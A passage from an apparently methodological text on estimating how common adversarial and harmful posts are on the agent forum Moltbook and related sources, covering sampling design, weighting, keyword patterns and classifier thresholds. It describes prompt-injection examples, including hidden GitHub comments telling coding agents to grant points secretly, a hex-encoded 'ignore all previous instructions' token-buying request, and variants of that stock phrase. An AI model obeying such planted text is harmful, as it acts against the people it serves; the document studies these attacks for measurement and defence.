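Clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of posts sampled from each account and ρ is the correlation between posts from the same account. When ρ is 0, posts from one account are no more alike than posts from different accounts, so clustering doesn't increase the variance. If every post from an account is a copy of the others, ρ is 1 and the m posts give only as much information as one.

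For a sample of 1,000 labelled posts from a site where the prevalence is 1%, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.6 points if the posts are independent. If they come from 100 accounts with ten posts each, and the correlation between posts from the same account (ρ) is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The sample then gives the same precision as about 270 independent posts, and the margin grows to ±1.2 points, which is more than the prevalence. Taking two posts from each of 500 accounts reduces the design effect to 1.3 and the margin to ±0.7 points.

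A simple random sample of individual posts avoids this loss of precision if the aim is only to describe the crawl. The loss returns when readers take the rate as evidence of how agents generally behave, even if the team labelled every post. If Jiang and colleagues' 44,376 posts were independent observations, the margin of error would be ±0.4 percentage points, but one account moved the rate by about nine percentage points.

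When clusters differ in size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of posts. For this crawl, m is about 464 if Hackerclaw's 4,535 posts count as perfect copies and all the others as independent. The whole crawl then gives about as much information as 96 independent posts, with a margin of ±8 points. Even 96 is too high, because the other posts include copies too.

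One way for a team to deal with clustering is to sample accounts first and then posts within them. Ayan found that the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of posts, while 28.7% of agents posted only once. One post from each of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts would describe the average account rather than the average post. To give every post the same chance of selection, the team can choose accounts with probability proportional to their number of posts, then label the same number of posts from each.

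Sampling by template works better for floods. The team groups near-copies, labels one post from each sampled group, and applies that label to every copy when calculating the rate. It can sample all the largest templates and a random selection of the rest. One label would then cover Hackerclaw's 4,535 posts, whereas a simple random sample of 381 posts, the number Jiang and colleagues gave to human annotators, would contain about 39 of them on average. Near-copies can differ in the part that matters, such as a link or wallet address, and checking several copies of each large template helps catch these differences.

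### Random and stratified samples

The simplest way to choose posts for careful human labelling is to give each post in the crawl the same chance of being picked. Jiang and colleagues' sample of 381 posts is large enough to estimate any share to within five percentage points. That is adequate for a common category, but at their malicious rate of 1.43%, the sample would contain only about five malicious posts.

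In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 from the 200,000 posts would contain about ten adversarial posts. The margin of error is 1.96·√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about ±0.6 percentage points, so an estimate of 1% could easily have been 0.5% or 1.5%. Annotators would spend most of their time on plainly harmless posts.

Stratified sampling uses an automatic labeller to direct that effort. The labeller in the example flags 1,600 of the 2,000 adversarial posts and misses the other 400. The team draws 500 posts at random from the flagged posts and 500 from the unflagged posts for people to label.

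| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the group | 11,500 | 188,500 |
| Posts people label | 500 | 500 |
| Adversarial posts expected | about 70 | about 1 |
| Posts that each labelled post represents | 23 | 377 |

About 71 of the 1,000 labelled posts are adversarial, but this 7.1% overstates the prevalence because the team deliberately oversampled flagged posts. The last row of the table corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each labelled post by one divided by its chance of selection. A flagged post had a 1 in 23 chance of selection, so it counts as 23 posts. An unflagged post had a 1 in 377 chance, so it counts as 377. The estimate is (70 × 23 + 1 × 377) / 200,000, or 0.99%.

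The margin falls to about ±0.4 points. A simple random sample would need nearly 2,200 posts to match that. Errors by the labeller don't bias the estimate, because people decide which sampled posts are adversarial. But a poor labeller would produce groups with similar prevalences, and dividing the posts would then do little to narrow the margin.

The unflagged group accounts for 83% of the variance in the estimate, even though people should find only about one adversarial post among the 500 they label from it. Finding one more would raise the estimate by 0.19 percentage points, as much as finding sixteen more in the flagged group.

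In about a third of such samples, the 500 unflagged posts will include no adversarial ones. The estimate is then about 0.8%, and the usual formula gives a margin of only ±0.17 percentage points, which excludes the true value of 1%. That margin is too narrow, because finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6% in the unflagged group, or some 1,100 missed posts.

Putting nearly all the labels on flagged posts, where attacks are easier to find, is therefore a mistake. With 900 flagged and 100 unflagged posts, the margin is about ±0.9 points, worse than for a simple random sample. The best split here is about 315 flagged and 685 unflagged, but its margin of ±0.39 points is barely better than that of an even split.

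A labeller that scores each post allows finer groups. Suppose 300 of the 400 missed posts are among the 18,850 unflagged posts with the highest scores. Labelling 400 flagged posts, 300 of those high-scoring unflagged posts and 300 of the other unflagged posts would narrow the margin to about ±0.33.

### Sampling by views and risk at Pinterest

Pinterest's daily system takes this idea further by giving every item its own chance of selection. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, the system starts with each item's views that day and a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. It calculates a sampling weight,

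w = viewsᵛ · (scoreᵞ + ε),

and draws each item with probability p, its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. With both at zero, every item has the same chance. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the chance is proportional to views. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or about twice the risk score is twice as likely to enter the sample. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a score of zero could be drawn, and items without a score receive a stand-in such as the day's median.

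A language model then labels the sampled items, between 10,000 and 100,000 a day in the configurations that the paper lists. If yᵢ is 1 when item i violates the policy and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that went to violating content is

estimate = Σ (viewsᵢ · yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (viewsᵢ / pᵢ).

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, based on 1943 work by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. Both sums run over the sampled items. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for unequal chances of selection, so the numerator estimates the views of violating content and the denominator estimates all views, apart from a shared factor that cancels.

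At Pinterest's settings, the views also cancel, because they appear both in the sums and in pᵢ. If ε is small enough to ignore, each draw counts in proportion to 1/score. In an invented sample of ten draws, four items have a risk score of 0.8 and six have 0.1.

| Draws | Risk score | Violating | Weight per draw | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

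Three of the ten items violate the policy, but the estimate is 3 × 1.25 / 65, or 5.8%. If one of the low-scoring items were also a violation, the estimate would rise to 21%. As with the unflagged posts on the invented forum, violations with low model scores affect the estimate most.

To detect samples in which a few items carry too much weight, Pinterest calculates the Kish effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish. With aᵢ as the weight of draw i, it is

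effective sample size = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ².

Equal weights give the actual number of draws. The ten draws above give 65² / 606.25, or about 7.

The formula for this number uses only the weights, not the labels, so it includes the precision lost through unequal weights but not the precision gained by finding more violations. The number can therefore mislead readers who take it as a measure of precision. For the stratified sample of 1,000 posts it is 561, although that sample is as precise as nearly 2,200 random posts.

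Dobi and colleagues' simulations show the same discrepancy. They created 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 cut the effective sample size to 43% of the number of draws. By the paper's rule of thumb, which treats the effective size as the size of a simple random sample, the confidence interval should have widened by about 50%. It instead narrowed by 46%, because the proportion of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%.

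Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. At γ = 2 the interval narrowed by roughly another 15%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. A fifth of the items sampled at γ = 4 were violations, but a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations, and they monitor both the number of violations and the effective sample size. In production, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

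The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, not how they are labeled. If Pinterest counted every item above a certain score as a violation, retraining the enforcement model could change the measured prevalence even when the content stayed the same. When the score is used only for sampling, a worse score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in their simulation, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. The effective sample size hardly changed, which is another reason to monitor the number of violations. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it samples with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree.

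Researchers studying Moltbook can't copy the system exactly because they lack view counts. They can count each post once instead of weighting it by views, which gives a share of posts rather than a share of views, and use any classifier's score to guide the sampling. Or they can sample templates and weight each one by its number of copies. The estimator then gives the share of adversarial posts, and a template with 5,000 copies needs only one label, however often the sampling selects it.

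## Labelling by keywords and patterns

The cheapest labeller is a list of words or phrases with a rule for deciding when a post matches. Two of the best-known Moltbook figures come from such lists: 18.4% of posts contained action-inducing language, and 0.35% matched patterns of prompt injection.

### From seed phrases to a matching rule

A team starts with seed phrases from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". Attackers vary their wording, so the team splits each phrase into slots and lists alternatives for each slot. With three verbs (ignore, disregard, forget), three adjectives (previous, prior, above), three nouns (instructions, commands, rules) and an optional "all", one seed becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 phrases. The team can write all 54 as a single pattern, called a regular expression.

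For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases. They built the list by taking seeds from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then varying the verbs, targets and identities in phrases meant to override instructions, change a model's role or extract its context. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for every phrase in a single pass through the text, so a longer list adds little to the search time. They considered machine-learning detectors but judged them too resource-intensive for so many pages.

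Researchers also have to decide how to match keywords, such as whether a keyword counts when it is part of a longer word. Zhang and colleagues found at least one cryptocurrency keyword in 76,359 of their 137,485 Moltbook posts (55.5%). They warn that the site's own name inflates this figure, because "MOLT", also the name of a token, appears in 44,094 posts. The share of posts with some other cryptocurrency keyword is therefore between 23.5%, if none of the "MOLT" posts contain another keyword, and 55.5%, if all of them do.

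Keyword labelling is also easy to repeat and audit, because the same list applied to the same posts always gives the same result, and anyone can look up which phrase caused a match. Manik and Wang released their scripts, so other researchers can reproduce their count exactly, but the reproduced count will contain the same errors as the original.

### A score that one word can trigger

Manik and Wang's Action-Inducing Risk Score is the number of cue words in a post divided by the post's length in tokens (roughly, words). The cues include verbs such as "do", "use", "run" and "execute", expressions of obligation such as "should", "must" and "need to", and markers such as "steps", "how to" and "instructions". A post counts as action-inducing if its score is above zero.

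Dividing by length doesn't change whether a score is above zero, so one cue anywhere in the post is enough. This rule produced the 18.4% figure, and harmless sentences can easily match it.

| Invented sentence | Cue |
|---|---|
| I use lists to keep my thoughts in order. | use |
| My owner has gone for a run. | run |
| Do lobsters dream? | do |
| Nobody should feel bad about forgetting. | should |

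"Paste your API key in a reply and I'll keep it safe" is the only dangerous request among these five sentences, but it contains none of the paper's example cues.

Long posts are also more likely to match. If one word in 200 is a cue and cues fall at random, a post of n words matches with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 10% for a post of 20 words, 39% for 100 words and 92% for 500 words. Two forums whose agents write in the same way could have very different match rates if one has longer posts. Requiring a minimum density of cues would reduce this effect, but a long post with a single dangerous command would then be labelled harmless.

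18.4% is lower than one might expect, given how common "do" and "should" are in English. Many of the posts may have been very short or in other languages, or the full list may be stricter than the printed examples suggest.

Manik and Wang say that the score reliably separates posts likely to prompt action from descriptive ones, but they report no comparison with human labels. They make clear that it measures language, not what agents did afterwards. Without a recall or a false positive rate, nobody can convert the 18.4% into a prevalence of risky instructions.

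### A detector for seven kinds of attack

Patterns written for particular attacks should produce fewer accidental matches than everyday verbs. Zhang and colleagues used such patterns to search for seven types of attack. They found 15,915 instances, which they describe as about 4% of all content, but that is 3.3% of their 483,065 posts and comments. The share of posts and comments that matched would be lower still if some matched more than one type.

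| Type | Share of matches | Approximate number | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| API injection | 61.5% | 9,790 | 2.03% |
| Social engineering | 31.9% | 5,080 | 1.05% |
| Prompt injection | 3.7% | 590 | 0.12% |
| Four other types | 2.9% | 460 | 0.10% |

API injection accounts for most of the total. Without it, the share of content labelled adversarial falls from 3.3% to 1.3%. The paper gives examples of four other types but neither defines nor illustrates this one. Agents post to Moltbook through its API, so harmless posts about API calls are probably common there.

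The paper's example of prompt injection is at best a borderline case. It is the bug report about Moltbook's voting system, whose exploit code targets the site and not the agents reading it.

A separate search in the same paper shows how much the choice of patterns matters. While looking for leaked passwords and system prompts, the team also counted attempts to manipulate agents, using phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "override". This search found 5,105 matches, or 1.06% of content. The attack detector's category for prompt injection, which is much the same, had about a ninth as many matches in the same posts and comments (0.12%). "Override" is a common word in programming, which may explain part of the gap. The team reports no human check of either search and acknowledges that its keyword methods may count too many attacks or too few.

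### Reading the matches

Khodayari and colleagues checked their 27,860 matches in Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 as instructions to an AI system, a precision of 43%. The false matches included tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem when it searched Common Crawl for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of its initial matches were harmless, many of them in research papers and security articles, so it used its Gemini model to classify the matches and then had people review the results.

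Khodayari and colleagues recorded up to 1,000 characters of context for each of the 27,860 matches and grouped those with the same phrase, context and position on the page. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what typical false matches looked like, then gave the same label to other matches with similar surroundings. For the unresolved cases, reviewers opened representative pages in a browser and read the remainder individually.

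A web server sends headers, lines of technical information that browsers don't display, before the page itself. The team counted every match in a header as genuine by rule, because a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" has no ordinary purpose there. Headers supplied 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed injections. Of the other 22,452 matches, only 6,667 (30%) were genuine.

Precision also depends on whether it is measured by page or by website. The team confirmed injections on 48% of the pages with a match but on only 29% of the websites, because some sites repeat one injection across many pages.

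All of this text comes from ordinary websites, not from agents, and some of the confirmed instructions are defensive, such as requests not to train on a page. The 43% is therefore a poor guide to the precision of a similar list on Moltbook. Precision can differ greatly even on another public site. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, built a comparable list of 3,721 phrases and tested it on a month of text from GitHub. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false, a precision of 6%.

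In their conclusion, they describe all 116 matches as people discussing, quoting or testing prompt injection, but in their own breakdown the largest group, 53 matches, was coincidental English such as "return exactly". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, 12 were tests of software for filtering or detecting attacks, and the other 22 included checklists and games. A rule that excludes quotations would have removed only some of the errors.

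### Searching for hidden text on GitHub

After this trial, Nakibly and Babo switched from searching for phrases to searching for concealed text. Text inside an HTML comment doesn't appear on a GitHub page, but an agent that reads the page's source receives it. A simple rule can find such comments whatever they contain. The program handled about 4,300 items a second on one laptop-class machine, fast enough to process all 142.7 million items, which both people and agents write, in about nine hours.

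Hidden text is usually harmless, so the team added several stages of filtering.

| Stage | What happens | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gather issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Hidden-text search | Keep items with HTML comments; drop known bots and routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Screening | A fast language model flags possible injections, including doubtful ones | 34,448 |
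| Second opinion | A stronger model discards false positives and labels the rest | 13,141 |
| Template check | Remove items whose hidden text all comes from the project's own forms | 5,251 |
| Manual review | People inspect each item on GitHub, with its project and, where relevant, its code | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects give contributors a template with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the template into every new issue or pull request. The models treated this guidance as text that the contributor had hidden.

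Only 43 of the 2,281 items that remained after manual review were attacks. Two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example with a hidden note to other agents that one of them had already claimed a task. The rest either restricted what agents could do or steered what they wrote.

Before the review, the stronger language model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items "attack". Reviewers confirmed 32 of these labels (3%). Of the rest, they found that 830 were not instructions to AI agents under the study's rules, 101 were projects coordinating their own agents, and 56 restricted agents or steered their writing.

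Many of these errors were hard to avoid from the text alone, because Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. The models had the title, the hidden text and limited information about the author and project, while the reviewers could inspect the whole item and the code that read it.

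Counting attacks by the model's labels would have given 7.1 per million items, 24 times the 0.3 per million that the reviewers confirmed. The 987 false attack labels amount to a false positive rate of only 0.0007% across everything collected, but attacks are so rare that there were still about 30 false labels for every correct one.

The model had labelled the other 11 confirmed attacks "content override", meaning text that steers what an agent writes. A team that reviewed only the items labelled as attacks would have missed a quarter of the 43. One account had filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on it to star and follow the account. These may be the same 11 items, in which case the model misjudged one template rather than 11 separate attacks.

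### Attacks without a listed phrase

Attackers can avoid a phrase list by using other words. In one of the GitHub attacks, a user of a small game requested a new command and hid instructions in the request for the coding agent to award the user a million points and keep this secret during review. The request is in plain English and contains no stock phrase about ignoring instructions.

A keyword search misses even the most familiar attack wording if the text is encoded. Nakibly and Babo found a project description containing an instruction, written in hexadecimal codes, that told language models to ignore all previous instructions and buy a token. Another attacker posted the same request twice, disguising the characters the second time. A list of English phrases also misses translations such as "ignora las instrucciones anteriores".

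Sometimes ordinary software changes the text enough to prevent a match. *AgentDojo* is a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent's tools return. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tried to label those tool outputs by searching for the exact planted text. The benchmark had split the longer injections across lines and added escape characters, so the search labelled every output containing one type of attack as harmless. Detectors that correctly flagged these outputs then appeared to raise false alarms. The researchers solved the problem by making each tool call twice, with and without the injection, and comparing the outputs.

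An injection may contain no explicit instruction. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200,000 résumés from job applicants and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these injections had no explicit instruction. The applicants had instead hidden extra skills or invented experience for the screening software to read. A list of instruction phrases would miss these injections and, if it made no false matches, would give a rate below 0.1%.

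Gradual persuasion is even harder to catch with a keyword list. One Moltbook post, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", used the language of philosophy and liberation to encourage agents to question their safety guidelines. An agent could also spread such an argument over twenty comments, each harmless when read alone. Adding words like "autonomy" to the list would catch more of these posts but also greatly increase the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues counted 31,893 mentions of autonomy and 38,838 of consciousness, many of them presumably in ordinary discussion.

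### Why checking matches doesn't reveal recall

In the running example of 200,000 posts, a search for telltale phrases marks 798. If a team reads all of them and finds that 600 are adversarial, the search's precision is 75%, and at least 0.3% of all posts are adversarial. But the team has read none of the other 199,202 posts, which could include few or many adversarial posts that the search missed.

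| Attacks missed | True prevalence | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35% | 75% | 86% | 0.10% |
| 1,400 | 1% | 75% | 30% | 0.10% |
| 19,400 | 10% | 75% | 3% | 0.11% |

Reading the matches gives the precision exactly. It also gives the false positive rate almost exactly, because the number of harmless posts is close to 200,000 in every row. Even careful reading by several people doesn't narrow down recall, because recall depends on how many attacks are among the unmatched posts.

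For this reason, Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound and say that the number of injections with unfamiliar, disguised or non-English wording remains unknown. Nakibly and Babo also note that manual review can't recover an attack that the language models missed. The screening model did not flag 4,868,029 items with hidden text. If one in 100,000 of those were an attack, the 49 additional attacks would more than double the total of 43. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, people would have to read about 300,000 of these items at random and find no attacks.

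Researchers can measure recall directly when they plant the attacks themselves, as in *AgentDojo*, because they know where every attack is. The result applies only to the wording they planted. A phrase list can find every copy of a stock injection and still miss most attacks on a real site.

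## Labelling by trained classifiers and language models

A keyword list finds only the wording that its compilers thought of. To catch attacks worded in new ways, researchers commonly use three kinds of labeller that take the whole post into account.

A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples. It gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, and researchers count every post above a chosen threshold as positive. Nearest-example labelling also uses labelled posts, but it compares the texts' embeddings and gives each new post the label of the examples closest to it in meaning. A language model can classify posts without labelled examples, using a codebook that defines each category in writing. Researchers can change the categories by editing the codebook.

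### How a threshold sets the raw share

In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue and Vance ran seven language models and seven trained classifiers on news-site comments that crowd workers had already rated. For the reference label, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, which gives a prevalence of 7.6% among 1.25 million comments. The raw shares from a few of the labellers show how much the measured prevalence depends on the rule for counting a comment as toxic.

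| Labeller | What counts as toxic | Recall | False positive rate | Raw share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Score above 0.6 | 35% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Detoxify | The highest-scoring 7.6% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Dynabench | Score above 0.5 | 16% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Answers "toxic" or "very toxic" | 65% | 18.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of a toxic answer above 0.5 | 92% | 54.1% | 57.0% |
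| Qwen2.5-7B | The highest-scoring 7.5% | 28% | 5.8% | 7.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, gives 57.0% or 7.5% on the same comments, depending only on the threshold. Researchers choose thresholds largely by convention. Yue and Vance treat 0.6 as the usual threshold for Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language, while *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations between people and a language model on social media, uses 0.9. The stricter threshold can only lower the 3.8%.

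Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, labels comments here as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". There is no numerical threshold, so what counts as toxic depends on the wording of these options and the model's tendencies. Haiku labelled almost three times as many comments toxic as the raters did.

Researchers can choose a threshold that makes the raw share match the human share, as in the second and last rows. This is a fair way to compare labellers, but it requires knowing the prevalence, which a study of new text is meant to measure. A raw share close to the correct one is also weak evidence that the individual labels are correct. Dynabench, a hate-speech classifier, gives a raw share within one percentage point of the correct one, although more than four in five of the comments it flags are not toxic.

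Some classifiers choose the most likely of several classes instead of applying a threshold, which can leave a class with almost no posts. For example, a post that scores 0.3 for anger and 0.4 for neutral counts as neutral. *The Moltbook Files* scored about 232,000 posts for 28 emotions and found anger to be the top emotion in only 63 of them (0.03%). A separate sentiment classifier rated 13.9% of the posts negative or very negative. Both figures are compatible with the 3.7% of posts that 10a Labs found toxic over a similar period, since a mocking post can be toxic without being angry.

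### Training on one mix of posts and labelling another

Attacks are so rare that a random training set would contain few of them, and a classifier could score well by never flagging anything. Teams therefore often train on balanced data, which has equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that a classifier that never flags anything would be right only about half the time on such data.

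The scores then reflect the balanced mix. A score of 0.9 means that nine in ten training posts with similar text were adversarial, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose that adversarial and harmless posts each look the same on the site as they did in training, and that only their proportions differ. If π is the adversarial share of the training data and θ the prevalence on the site, Bayes' rule gives

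odds on the site = odds in training × [θ / (1 − θ)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If adversarial posts make up 50% of the training data (π) but only 1% of the posts being measured (θ), the odds that a post with a score of 0.9 is adversarial are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so eleven in twelve such posts are harmless. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this kind of change in proportions prior probability shift and notes that researchers can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule without training a new model.

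The next table applies such a classifier to the running example, in which 1% of 200,000 posts are adversarial. It assumes that the log-odds of the scores are normally distributed among both adversarial and other posts, with equal spread. The earlier labeller is this classifier at a threshold of 0.73, where recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Raw share | Precision |
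|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 89% | 10.7% | 11.5% | 8% |
| 0.73 | 80% | 5.0% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 64% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 28% |
| 0.96 | 49% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.37% | 73% |

A threshold of 0.50 makes the fewest errors on the balanced training data. But on the site, where harmless posts outnumber attacks 99 to 1, it overstates prevalence more than elevenfold.

Choosing the threshold at which the classifier makes the fewest errors on the site doesn't give the right share either. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) describes experiments that first estimate the prevalence by other methods, then move the threshold to the most accurate value for that prevalence. In the example, this threshold is 0.99 and gives a raw share of 0.37%. The classifier makes few errors there because it flags only near-certain cases, but it misses almost three-quarters of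 the attacks. Such a threshold is useful for classifying individual posts, but the prevalence estimate has to come from the earlier step.

### Three studies with nearly the same harm categories

Three Moltbook studies use almost the same definitions of harm with different labellers. Jiang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a five-level codebook. 10a Labs used nearly the same wording but left out the "edgy" level. Its language model first separated benign posts from the rest, then chose a type of harm. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues extended the labels from Jiang and colleagues to other posts and comments by nearest-example labelling.

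| | Jiang and colleagues | *When Agents Talk* | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 44,376 posts | 228,684 posts | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments |
| Period | 27–31 January | 28 January–13 February | 27 January–9 March |
| Safe | 73.0% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | 8.4% | no such class | 33.3% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
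| Total harmful | 18.6% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are similar because the toxic share is 6.7 percentage points lower in *When Agents Talk* but the manipulative share is 6.2 points higher.

The periods overlap, so we can estimate how much of this difference is due to the dates. Suppose the 10a Labs crawl contains all the posts that Jiang and colleagues labelled, and that both labellers agreed on them. The remaining 184,308 posts, mostly from February, would then be 2.1% toxic, 14.4% manipulative and 1.5% malicious. Outside the hour of the Hackerclaw flood, the posts that Jiang and colleagues labelled were 1.8% toxic, 5.4% manipulative and 1.6% malicious. On these assumptions, the flood explains most of the difference in toxicity, but manipulation would have had to rise from 5.4% to 14.4% within two weeks.

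The two labellers may have classified the spam differently, however. 10a Labs assigned any post that fitted several classes to the most severe one, so a hostile slogan that fitted both "manipulative" and "toxic" would be labelled "manipulative". Even if its labeller marked all 7,179 posts in the two spam campaigns as manipulative, 10.1% of the other posts would still be labelled manipulative, nearly twice 5.4%. Either manipulation became much more common in February or the 10a Labs labeller applied the class more broadly. Running both labellers on the same posts would show which.

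10a Labs checked its labels, but the check provides no error rates. Specialists reviewed about 400 posts alongside the model's labels and used the difficult cases to improve the prompts. They disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative class. A cybersecurity specialist also reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious, which can remove false positives but can't reveal malicious posts the model missed.

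The close agreement on malicious posts may also hide differences in what those posts contain. 10a Labs describes the class as explicit technical exploitation, including scams. But its second-largest cluster of malicious posts, about 180 posts by two accounts, is misinformation predicting the collapse of civilisation, with no obvious exploit.

### What 91.86% accuracy leaves open

Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 agreed with their human labels on 91.86% of 381 posts (350 posts). They don't say whether this figure refers to the harm level, the nine topic categories the model also assigned, or both.

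Based on the published shares, a random sample of 381 posts would contain about 278 safe, 32 edgy, 40 toxic, 26 manipulative and 5 malicious posts. A labeller that called every post safe would be 73% accurate. One that missed all five malicious posts and labelled everything else correctly would be 98.7% accurate, well above the published figure. The 31 errors could therefore include all of the malicious posts or none of them.

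False positives could have an even larger effect on the malicious share. If four of the 31 errors were non-malicious posts that GPT-5.2 marked as malicious, the false positive rate for the class would be about 1.1%. At that rate, GPT-5.2 would mark about 1% of the whole crawl as malicious even if it contained no malicious posts, and the published share is only 1.43%. An accuracy of 91.86% therefore can't show whether the malicious share is accurate or made up mostly of errors.

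Even a perfect score on the five malicious posts would not have shown much, because a labeller that recognises only 60% of such posts would still get all five right about 8% of the time. A study needs to measure the labeller's recall and false positive rate for a rare class on many more examples than a random sample of this size can supply.

### Propaganda on Moltbook

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, measured a narrower kind of manipulation. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, two yes-or-no questions about each of 673,127 posts from the Observatory Archive. One was whether the post was propaganda, meaning that it both used a recognisable persuasive technique, such as a slogan or an appeal to fear, and deliberately tried to shape a collective attitude or behaviour. The other was whether the post was political, meaning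 that it concerned a subject such as government, law or war. The prompts contained definitions but no worked examples.

The model labelled 6.3% of posts as propaganda, 2.5% as political and 1.0% as both. It answered separate questions about subject and technique, so it could label a recruitment drive for an invented religion as propaganda and a neutral post about an election as only political. The separate labels also make it possible to compare propaganda rates, which were 42% among political posts and 5.4% among the others.

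Two experts independently labelled 800 posts, 400 for each question, which the researchers had selected to include both positive and negative model labels. For propaganda, the model agreed with one expert at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 and with the other at 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jose and colleagues describe these values as substantial agreement, but this level of agreement doesn't establish that 6.3% is close to the prevalence.

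Suppose the model flagged half of the 400 posts labelled for propaganda. A kappa of 0.64 would then mean that it disagreed with the expert on 72 posts. If the expert's labels are correct, the implied prevalence depends on how many of those 72 posts the model had flagged.

| Disagreements among 200 flagged posts | Disagreements among 200 unflagged posts | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 4% |
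| 36 | 36 | 22% |
| 0 | 72 | 40% |

The unflagged half has far more influence on the estimate because each of its posts represents about fifteen times as many posts on the site as a flagged post does. Most of the disagreements were probably among the flagged posts, as is usual with a rare category, which would put the prevalence near the low end. Readers could confirm this only if the paper reported the counts for the two halves separately.

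The model also labelled 22% of comments under propaganda posts and 19% of comments under other posts as propaganda. Both figures are about three times the share among posts. Either agents use more propaganda in comments, or the model makes more false positives on them. The experts' sample contained only posts, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

### Copying labels to nearby posts

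This gap between posts and comments matters for the results of Zerhoudi and colleagues because 84% of their items are comments. If their posts had the same manipulative share as those of Jiang and colleagues, 6.7%, about 19% of their comments would have to be manipulative to produce the overall 17.3%. That is plausible given what Jose and colleagues found, so including comments could explain the whole increase in manipulation. The malicious share is harder to explain this way, because 8.3% of comments would have to be malicious, almost six times the share of posts.

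The labelling method is another possible cause. Zerhoudi and colleagues converted the 44,376 posts labelled by Jiang and colleagues to embeddings. They used k-means clustering to divide the posts at each harm level into 20 groups and calculated the centre, or centroid, of each group. Each new post or comment then received the harm level of the most similar of the 100 centroids. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the original labels to two human experts, but people labelled only 381 of the posts, and GPT-5.2 labelled the full set. Labelling by centroid can therefore reproduce GPT-5.2's errors and add new ones.

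Each class has 20 centroids regardless of how common it is, so the safe class has one for about every 1,620 labelled posts and the malicious class has one for about every 32. Malicious posts make up 1.4% of the labelled posts but account for 20% of the centroids. Choosing the nearest centroid ignores these frequencies, so the method resembles a classifier trained on equal numbers of posts from each class. For example, if 1,020 posts about wallets and passwords were about equally close to a safe and a malicious centroid, and only 20 of them were malicious, the method would still label about 510 as malicious.

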